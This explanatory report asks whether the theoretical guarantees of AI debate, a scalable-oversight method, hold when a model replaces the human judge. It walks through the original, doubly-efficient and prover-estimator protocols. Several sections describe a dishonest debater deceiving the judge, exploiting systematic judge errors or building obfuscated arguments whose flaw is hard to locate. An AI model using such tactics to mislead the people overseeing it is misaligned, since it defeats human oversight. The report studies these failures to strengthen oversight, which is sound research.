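# Do the theoretical guarantees of AI debate hold when the judge is a model instead of a human?

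## What is AI debate, and how did model judges enter it?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how people can give accurate feedback on tasks that exceed their skill or time.

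The proposal starts by ranking tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform others but can recognise a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might itself be mistaken, and then something has to expose that mistake. In a debate, the AI systems keep responding to each other's objections until the person has enough information to decide.

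Theorems about debate show that honest argument wins under stated conditions. In these theorems, the judge is a source of answers that are correct by definition and represent human judgement. Many recent experiments use a language model as the judge instead.

### The game

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
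3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses, so each debater does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge follows plain-language instructions, such as to pick the debater who made the more useful true statement. One model can play both sides, a technique called self-play that had already produced superhuman Go programs. Self-play also keeps the two sides equal in strength, which matters because a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. After training, the debate is no longer needed, and the model can stop at step 2 and just answer.

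Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would give Bob the win. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Alaska then looks right, until Bob answers that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is no reason to stop, because in this example the judge could have felt certain too early twice, first about Bali and then about Alaska.

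Such a debate leaves out a great deal, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and the whole case for Hawaii. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, which is too large to show anyone, and the debate follows only one branch. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because switching concedes that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. One branch can still be informative about the whole tree if both debaters are strong enough to pick the most damaging argument at each turn. Similarly, a single game between two professionals is evidence about which of them plays better Go, even for an amateur who can't evaluate the moves.

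Later protocols narrow the debate explicitly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debaters who zoom in on one sub-problem after another, while the judge rules only on the last, called the leaf question. In the holiday debate, the leaf question would be whether the passport service really takes two weeks.

Debate's usefulness depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Two rules are meant to help it hold. Both debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a false one. And a debater wins by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, however many good points the opponent has made. Irving and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that the second rule is unnatural for human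 judges, who may still believe the opponent's more moving argument after a weaker one has been refuted.

### Terms from complexity theory and game theory

Most of the theory of debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as their working definition of "efficient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a divisor, which needs at most about five steps per digit, with looking for a number's factors by trying every candidate, which takes exponential time because each added digit multiplies the number of steps. Aaronson (2011), in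 *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Later sections use three classes of problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains those whose solutions such an algorithm can check, even if finding a solution is very hard, as with a large Sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, possibly taking exponential time, such as perfect play in a game of Go with a cap on the number of turns. PSPACE includes all of NP, which includes all of P. Nobody has proved that the three differ, though Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP are different.

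Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a statement and returns "true" or "false", and then matched these classes to ways of supervising an AI system. Unaided, H can handle problems in P. If an AI system proposes solutions and H only checks them, H can handle NP. In a two-move debate, Alice proposes, Bob replies and H decides, so Alice wins only if she has a proposal that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another layer of this kind, and with polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can handle all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against concluding from this that a person could supervise AI systems solving PSPACE problems, because the theory covers how answers are certified but not how a model learns the right ones.

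Unlike H, human judgement can't be written down as a program, so later proofs represent it with an oracle, a black box that answers any short question in one step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the oracle O as a function that takes a string of fixed length and returns 0 or 1. O stands for human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results or camera readings. In a second version, O's answers are random and drawn independently each time, to reflect the fuzziness of real judgement. In its basic form, O cannot be mistaken, because the correct answer to the main question is defined as whatever an agreed computation produces when O answers its queries.

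Completeness and soundness are older terms from the study of interactive proofs. Aaronson explains them with a story about Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard who wants to convince a sceptical King Arthur of a claim. A good protocol lets Merlin convince Arthur of truths (completeness) and keeps him from convincing Arthur of falsehoods (soundness). Debate has two debaters in place of Merlin, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt the definitions. This report follows the theory papers in calling the judge the verifier. Debater A argues for a claim, and debater B argues against it.

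- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest A gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, an honest B holds the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever A does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. In both conditions, the dishonest side may use unlimited computation, while the honest side must stay within a stated budget. Unlike in an Arthur-Merlin proof, soundness also depends on B, because the verifier needs B's help to catch a false claim.

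A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that at every equilibrium of the debate game both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a protocol's success by a related condition, that the answering debater is correct on almost all questions at every equilibrium. Neither condition shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play should converge stably, and Buhl and colleagues list convergence as a claim that a developer would have to support with separate evidence.

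### The judge as a model

The paper that introduced the game also proposed a model judge, because human time is expensive and there may be too little of it to judge every debate. Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward predictor, a model that predicts the human verdict, to judge most debates in place of people. They built on a method for learning a reward from human preferences that Christiano and others published in 2017.

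They did not think the predictor had to be as capable as the debaters, because the whole scheme already assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They inferred from this that the predictor could make do with less training data. They also proposed showing the same debates to the predictor and to a human and measuring how closely their verdicts match. Both points are sensible, but a model that can follow a debate may still disagree with people about some particular type of argument, and the check can reveal this only if the debates include that type.

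Other passages in the paper treat a non-human judge as unremarkable. It refers to a "human or human surrogate judge", and in its one experiment, a game about handwritten digits, a trained image classifier decided the winner. It also describes AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, as debate with the rules of Go in place of the human. Those rules can't misjudge the winner because they define who has won, but a model trained to predict human verdicts can get them wrong. The paper's complexity theory doesn't account for such errors because it treats judges as "limited but free of error", a simplification the paper calls for later work to remove.

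Brown-Cohen and colleagues saved human time differently. In the training they describe, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what a person would say, but a human rater answers each time the verifier queries the oracle. A debate therefore needs as many human judgements as the verifier makes queries, and their protocols keep that number small and constant.

Experimenters have more often kept the questions and replaced the human judges with models, in several ways that differ in how they bear on the theorems. A judge trained to imitate human verdicts is closest to the 2018 proposal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements from two earlier sets of experiments. Without this training, the judge's stated probabilities were overconfident, and when a single model argued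 one side with no opponent, the judge agreed with it 72% of the time, although that side was right only half the time. The debaters were versions of Llama 3, which comes from a different developer, so they did not share a base model with the judge.

Prompting a general language model to judge takes fewer resources than training one on verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used eight prompted judges, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Llama model, and also collected 507 decisions from human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The paper describes the judge as "either a human or a weaker model", treating the two as alternatives, whereas in the 2018 proposal the model stood in for a human judge and was useful to the extent that it matched the human.

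The judge may also be a copy of the debaters or a closely related model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to argue both sides, while the judge, a smaller model from the same family called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the reward.) They regard using a previous-generation model as the judge as a natural path for AI development. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge, each with both models from the same developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B.

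These descriptions overlap because imitation and prompting are ways of making a judge, while kinship is a relation between the judge and the debaters. Elasky and colleagues used prompted siblings of the debaters as judges. Carro and colleagues also used one, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge debates between copies of a later Claude model.

### Two separate questions

Let O′ be the model that answers in place of the human-judgement oracle O. A given theorem still applies if O′ meets the formal conditions that the proof places on an oracle. Even then, the result proved for O′ may not be the result anyone wanted.

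The holiday debate shows how the guarantees can hold even when the judge is wrong. Suppose the model judge always says that an expedited passport takes six weeks, when it really takes two. The judge still qualifies as an oracle, because it is a fixed function that returns an answer in one step. Its answer rules out Bali, so Alice wins every well-played debate by arguing for Alaska, and completeness and soundness both hold. The traveller then goes to Alaska because of the judge's error about passports.

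Buhl and colleagues build this separation into their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Their judge is a simulation of human judgement, and they require two limits on its systematic errors, since they expect random errors to average out over training. The first limits how far human judgement departs from reality, and would be necessary even if people judged every debate. The second limits how far the simulation departs from human judgement, and is necessary only because a model replaces the human judge. For an imitation judge, the comparison proposed in 2018 gives at least an estimate of the second error. Nobody trains a prompted judge to match human verdicts on debates, so any agreement with them is a by-product of its general training, and the extent of that agreement is unknown until someone measures it.

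## What do the original and doubly-efficient proofs assume about the judge?

The first theorem about debate replaces the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE "we can choose a polynomial time judge" under which optimal play with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Theorists write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of problems such games can settle.

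In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H returns 1. The two-line proof starts from the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this shape. Irving and colleagues use the H in that formula as the judge.

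Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the best algorithm they cite still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until a single number is left.

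With n = 4, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She correctly counts four below 8, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks that range. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, and two splits later Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. H tests 15, and Bob wins. H has done only some addition and one primality test. If Alice had claimed six, all her counts could have been true, leaving Bob no false count to challenge.

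This H works because it tests primality correctly. In the theorem, the problem comes first, and the judge is chosen to fit it. A judge chosen beforehand would also settle some problem, but it might not be the intended one. If H mistook 15 for a prime, optimal play would lead to the answer that there are seven primes below 16. Alice would lose if she gave the correct answer, six, because Bob could steer the debate to 15.

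*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* defines this fit. A verifier is valid if, on every question, exactly one of the two answers has a defence that survives all replies. It validates the truth if that answer is always the true one. A judge who believes any confident opening speech is not a valid verifier, because the first debater could successfully defend either yes or no.

The 2018 proof leaves out judges' errors, so it gives no reason to think that people meet this condition. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there is some threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above it. They worry, among other things, about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggest taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight,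 teaching people to judge, or keeping to questions that people judge well if people fall below the threshold.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (ICML 2024) built their theory around the oracle O instead of a known algorithm like H.

The conference slides for doubly-efficient debate list what the 2018 model lacked. That model did not account for noise in human judgement and set no tight limit on how much human judgement a debate uses. It also gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, so honesty might win only through a brute-force search that no real model could perform. Doubly-efficient debate is so named because it limits the resources of both the honest debater and the verifier.

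The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that an efficient verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning one powerful prover, but it fails once the computation may consult an oracle, a black box that answers queries. DEBATE = PSPACE holds whatever oracle the parties consult, so its proof can't depend on the oracle's answers being wise, or even true. Complexity theorists say that such a result relativizes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) concludes that adding a second, opposing prover is one way to get a result that relativizes.

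The doubly-efficient theory starts from an agreed procedure M, such as a plan in plain language, that would answer the question x if someone carried out all T steps. Some steps are mechanical, and others require a yes-or-no answer from O. The theory counts M's result as the right answer. Carrying out M in full could take thousands of human judgements, and debate is a way to check the result with far fewer.

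The judge in this theory has two parts. V is the set of rules for deciding who won, and O answers the queries that V makes. Human raters provide these answers, while the debaters, A and B, rely on predictions learned in pretraining and self-play, which they may use however they like to win. "The use of actual humans is necessary for assurance purposes," Brown-Cohen and colleagues write, because they want trained models to make decisions that actual people would agree with.

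The raters take part only in training. When somebody later uses the system, A and B still run the protocol, and the user trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

### Checking one step

The simplest protocol assumes that the oracle O always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A claims that the machine M returns yes on input x, and debater B disputes it.

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M, with the result of every step.
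2. B names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. V reads only those entries and carries out the step itself, asking O if the step calls for a judgement. A wins if the result matches its entry, and B wins if it doesn't.

If the right answer is yes, an honest A records M's actual steps, and every entry passes the check. If the right answer is no, A's transcript ends in yes although M ends in no. Some entry must then fail to follow from the earlier ones, or the transcript would match M's and end in no. An honest B runs M, finds that entry and names it. The honest debater wins every time, so completeness c is 1 and soundness s is 0. B can always find the error because it has enough compute to run M, which isn't the case for the obfuscated arguments in the next section.

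Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, not much more than it takes to run M once. V needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to O, and it needs at most one answer from O, however long M runs. In their example of a language model that drafts contracts, a rater would read a few sentences around the disputed point, regardless of the contract's length.

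They call this a protocol with cross-examination. The term covers both letting V read only part of the transcript and questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. Deleting the earlier messages from a language model's context is enough to make such a copy. Their protocol without cross-examination is slower and resembles the prime-counting debate. A states what M's memory contains halfway through the run, B picks the half that it disputes, and the debaters repeat this until one step is left. V has to check a full snapshot of the memory for each round.

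Saving human time means the verdict can depend on a single answer from O. This is harmless in the proof because O's answer is right by definition.

### When people disagree

In the second version of the theory, where O's answers are random, each query is like V asking a randomly chosen person. The right answer to x is yes if M returns yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3.

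When the computation uses randomness, a dishonest A could choose the "random" outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the whole run is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 but did not solve it. The new protocol stops A from choosing the outcomes. In each round, A announces a probability p that the next entry is 1. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and cross-examination keeps either from choosing its number in response to the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p and 0 otherwise. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the result is random too.

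B may stop the debate in any round and challenge p. V then asks O the same question many times, and A loses if the fraction of yes answers is too far from p. If B never challenges p, the last entry decides the debate.

A could still shade each p by an amount too small for V to detect. Shifts of about 1/T per step can add up to a completely different result over T steps, so the proof needs a limit on how sensitive M is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call M K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input and every other oracle O′,

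When O′ replaces O, the probability that M returns yes changes by less than K times the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question.

They explain the condition with a survey. Suppose M estimates the share of a population that would say yes. If each person's probability of saying yes shifts by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate shifts by the same amount, so K is about 1. Now suppose M asks whether the number of yes answers is odd. If a thousand people are all certain to say no, the number of yes answers is zero, which is even. If each of them instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the number is odd about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, and Chen and colleagues take a similar view of any result that a few changed human answers would overturn.

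The main result, Theorem 6.2, is that if M is K-Lipschitz, a debate protocol exists with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. V makes a number of queries proportional to K², and each honest debater needs time proportional to K²T log T. The soundness figure is the sum of the probability that M itself returns yes when the right answer is no (up to 1/3) and the contributions from undetected shading (at most 1/150) and unlucky samples (1/25 and 1/50).

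The protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a plan with a million steps, K has to be well under a thousand. Every procedure satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but then K² is larger than T, and running M directly would take less effort.

Even a constant number of queries can be large. For K = 1, V has to check p to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples from O with the constants in the written proof. The proof was probably not optimised for this, but measuring a frequency that precisely would still take hundreds of thousands of answers. Nobody will collect that many human answers to settle one step of one debate. A model could supply them, so the number of samples required is a reason to replace human raters with a model.

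*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the protocol correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with different constants and a slightly weaker condition on M than the original theorem. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that human raters behave like O.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan M has four steps: search the literature, select the sound studies, run the statistical analysis and measure how much the studies differ. Selecting a study means judging whether it has a clear methodological flaw, and that question goes to O. Suppose A excludes a study and states a 3/4 probability that a person would find such a flaw in it, and B objects. Human raters then check the study. A wins if close to three quarters of them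 find the flaw, and otherwise B wins.

In a further version, A also writes the plan and justifies each step. M's first instruction is then to check that every step is clearly correct. The human judgement represented by O must therefore settle whether the method is sound, as well as whether A followed it.

### Does the judge have to be honest, independent or weak?

The definitions in these theorems do not explicitly require the judge to tell the truth, have no ties to the debaters or be less capable than they are.

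An honest judge, in the formal sense, applies V's rules and returns O's answer. The proofs don't assume that this answer is true. Suppose a caffeine study has a real flaw that nine raters in ten would miss. A's honest strategy is to announce a 10% probability that a rater would find the flaw. If A announces 100% because the flaw is real, it breaks the protocol and will lose if B objects.

The connection to the world has to come from a separate assumption. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, the theory assumes that M would be safe if run in full with human answers. M would therefore have to ask enough people to average out the noise in their answers and avoid questions that people systematically get wrong, which the post calls "a lot to ask of M".

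The theorems require only one debater to be honest. Chen and colleagues list among debate's assumptions that the two models have the same computational abilities and that one of them is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate does not require equal abilities, because its honest strategy beats an opponent with unlimited computing power. It still requires one debater to play that strategy, and the proofs show only that the strategy exists and wins more often than not.

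The term "independent" applies to O only in the stochastic version, where each query gets a fresh random draw. Asking one rater the same question a thousand times therefore doesn't count as getting a thousand opinions. The term doesn't refer to whether the judge and the debaters resemble each other.

The proofs assume that the debaters know the judge very well. A and B can query the same O that V queries, which in practice means that they predict its answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry that this overstates how accurate real models are, and they ask whether an approximate copy of O would be enough for the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a similar description of the standard analysis, in which the first debater always proposes the answer that the verifier supports if both debaters know the verifier.

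The proofs do require O to stay the same function whatever the debaters do. Debaters can influence which questions O receives, but they can't change its answer to a given question. This premise is weaker than it sounds, because the wording is part of the question. If a flattering description of a study gets a yes and a plain description gets a no, these are two different questions under the theory, each with its own correct answer. A judge whose standards drift from one debate to the next does violate the premise, because the same wording then gets different answers.

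The proofs represent the judge's weakness as limits on the verifier V's running time and number of queries, and they show that a verifier within those limits is good enough. The guarantee also holds for a stronger judge that follows the same rules and leaves its extra ability unused. With unlimited time, the judge could run M without any debate, which would make the debate unnecessary but not unsound. A stronger judge loses the guarantee only if it drops the rules and decides on its own impression, because it is then no longer the verifier in the proof.

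*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also measures the judge's work. It introduces debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a verifier must inspect to decide a question correctly.

The theory sets a minimum for the judge's ability. V must be able to carry out any single step of M, and O must have an answer to every question that M can ask. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in which a judge who has never heard of a functor can still spot a contradiction. Both debaters accept that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but one of them denies that the free functor is unique. They treat it as an experimental question whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

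People must also be able to check the transcript as a whole, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this as a key limitation. If a model reaches its answer by reasoning that it can't lay out in steps people can judge, there is no M to debate about.

### An oracle that is "likely to be flawed"

Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss replacing the oracle O, which represents human judgement, in an open problem called "The Power of the Verifier". They write that human judgement is fallible and that current methods train reward models to approximate it from a limited number of samples, and they conclude that the oracle in practical settings is "likely to be flawed". They also write that actual humans are necessary for assurance, so they expect practice to depart from the conditions they set for the theory.

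"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" presents Theorem 6.2 as a partial answer because it tolerates noise. If 60% of people answer a question correctly, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time, but if 60% get it wrong, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. More samples make M's result reflect the majority opinion more reliably, whether or not that opinion is right.

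Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask whether debate could work with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. They suggest modeling the errors as falling either on any set of questions up to a certain size, as if an adversary had placed them, or on a set chosen at random. In the ICML version, they add that a better model of the judge might separate real disagreement among people from ignorance of the truth. Their slides describe systematic errors as the harder case because debaters may exploit questions that human judges reliably get wrong.

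The protocols make this easy, since in the cross-examination protocol B chooses the one step that V checks. A theory that treats O as a black box can't correct for this, because the protocol has no information about where O's errors are. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as a black box.

The AI Security Institute's post proposes assuming that the oracle is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though we don't know which ones. The fraction depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could send them an unusual selection, almost all of which they get wrong.

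## What do the protocols for recursive arguments assume about the judge?

In doubly-efficient debate, the first debater writes out every step of the argument, which is practical only if the argument is short enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why it may be too long. A model may have learned shortcuts that reach an answer in a few steps, while a version people could check step by step would be far too long for the model to produce. Recursive decomposition avoids writing out the long version. One debater splits the claim into subclaims, the debate moves to one of these, and the splitting continues until the debate reaches a leaf question, which is not split further.

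*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from programming. Alice, a coding model, submits a large change to a program. Bob reviews it and objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input, and Bob disputes the step that calls an outside library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to check which version the company runs and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

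### Obfuscated arguments

Bob can win the programming debate because he knows where the bug is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judge, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't say which step is wrong.

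In the standard example, x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can tell she is wrong by using the Miller-Rabin test, a fast check for primality that doesn't reveal the factors. The smaller factor must be below the square root of x, so Alice splits the numbers up to that point into ten ranges, sized so that each seems equally likely to contain the factor, and claims that none of them does. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor x, and no published algorithm can do that in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

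The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could always find the false count in the prime-counting debate because he could recount each half himself.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks some statement S that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that S is true and that S implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether S is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater then splits each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

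A long honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one to a judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the debaters' probabilities for a final statement were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. They noted that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident about such statements to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

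One early idea was to let the second debater challenge the first to solve related subproblems, to test whether anybody can solve problems of that kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that this works in some cases but not others.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong, so an honest Bob no longer has to find the flaw himself. Similarly, a code reviewer often can't find a bug by reading, but can say which parts look risky and ask for tests of them.

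The debate has d levels of splitting and runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
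3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. These may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
4. Random draws turn Bob's probabilities into answers, and the aggregator (the agreed rule for combining them) produces an answer m to the current claim, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. If Bob's earlier probability for the claim was p, Alice earns m − p if she said "too low" and p − m if she said "too high". A negative amount is a loss. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
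5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a leaf question.
6. A fresh copy of Alice, which has seen none of the debate, supplies the piece of evidence that the leaf question is about. The judge rules on it, and the ruling takes the place of m in the reward.

Each round carries more weight than the one before, for reasons explained below.

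The hard-to-factor number shows why obfuscation no longer helps Alice. Bob knows that x is composite, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of zero. He also says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor, with a 10% chance for each. These estimates agree with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She then picks a range, for which Bob has put the chance of "no factor here" at 90%. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages out to zero, as does saying "too high". Alice can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

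Alice would know more if she had made x herself by multiplying two primes. She could then pick a range she knew was empty and gain 0.1 every time. The proof rules this out by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy in his calculation. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, Irving describes the requirement as "B knows what A knows". It is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model, but Irving does not expect it to hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

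### Stability and the corrected theorem

The protocol can make a true claim hard for an honest prover to defend, because Bob can attack it by lowering his probability for every subclaim a little. If small errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion, he can be badly wrong about the main claim without making a large error in any subclaim for Alice to point to.

The theorem therefore includes a condition called ρ-stability. Suppose that, for each subclaim taken by itself, Bob's estimates give the wrong answer a probability of at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the combined answer is then wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how Bob's errors on different subclaims are correlated. A lower ρ means the argument is more robust to these errors.

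For example, suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. Seventeen of those 66, just over a quarter, would have to change sides to overturn the majority. If Bob gives each paper a 1% chance of being wrong, he can overturn the majority at most about 4% of the time, even if he makes all his errors coincide, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 50. A proof in which all q steps must be right has a ρ of q.

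The first preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects. The preprint used a stricter notion of stability, with ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink at every step up from the subclaims to the main claim. Barnes pointed out in 2025 that this excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof. The revision allows ρ to be larger than 1 and lets the size of the rewards depend on ρ.

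Each round now has ρ times the weight of the round before. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the reward for matching Bob's first draw has a weight of 1/256, the three consistency checks have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's ruling has a weight of 1. The first four weights add up to only about a third of the ruling's weight.

In a small example, the growing weights make a dishonest estimate worse for Bob than an honest one. Suppose there is one level of splitting, ρ is 4, and the right answer is yes. The weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob honestly says 100%, Alice gets 1/16. If he says 20%, he lowers her average first reward by 0.05, and she says "too low". Bob could then give honest probabilities for the subclaims, in which case the aggregator returns yes and Alice gets a quarter of 0.8, which is 0.2. Or he could keep his estimates consistent with 20%. Stability then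 means that he is wrong by at least 0.2 on some subclaim. Alice picks that one, the judge rules on it, and she gets at least 0.2 at full weight. Either way, Bob lowers Alice's first reward by 0.05 but gives her at least 0.2 later.

Theorem 6.1 states its two guarantees as average payoffs to Alice instead of chances of winning.

- Completeness: suppose that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that her decompositions are ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then, on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
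- Soundness: for any strategy that Alice uses and any positive number η, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256 per debate. One who is right half the time can be held to 1/512 plus η. The gap is small, but it doesn't depend directly on the number of subclaims. In a simple recursive debate with 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a Bob who picked subclaims at random might need about 970,000 debates to find one flaw. With ρ = 4, training needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates before the reward provides a useful signal.

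Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her from winning even when her argument is fragile and nobody can answer the subclaims. But an honest Alice with a fragile argument may know the truth and still be unable to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for questions that rest on noisy evidence.

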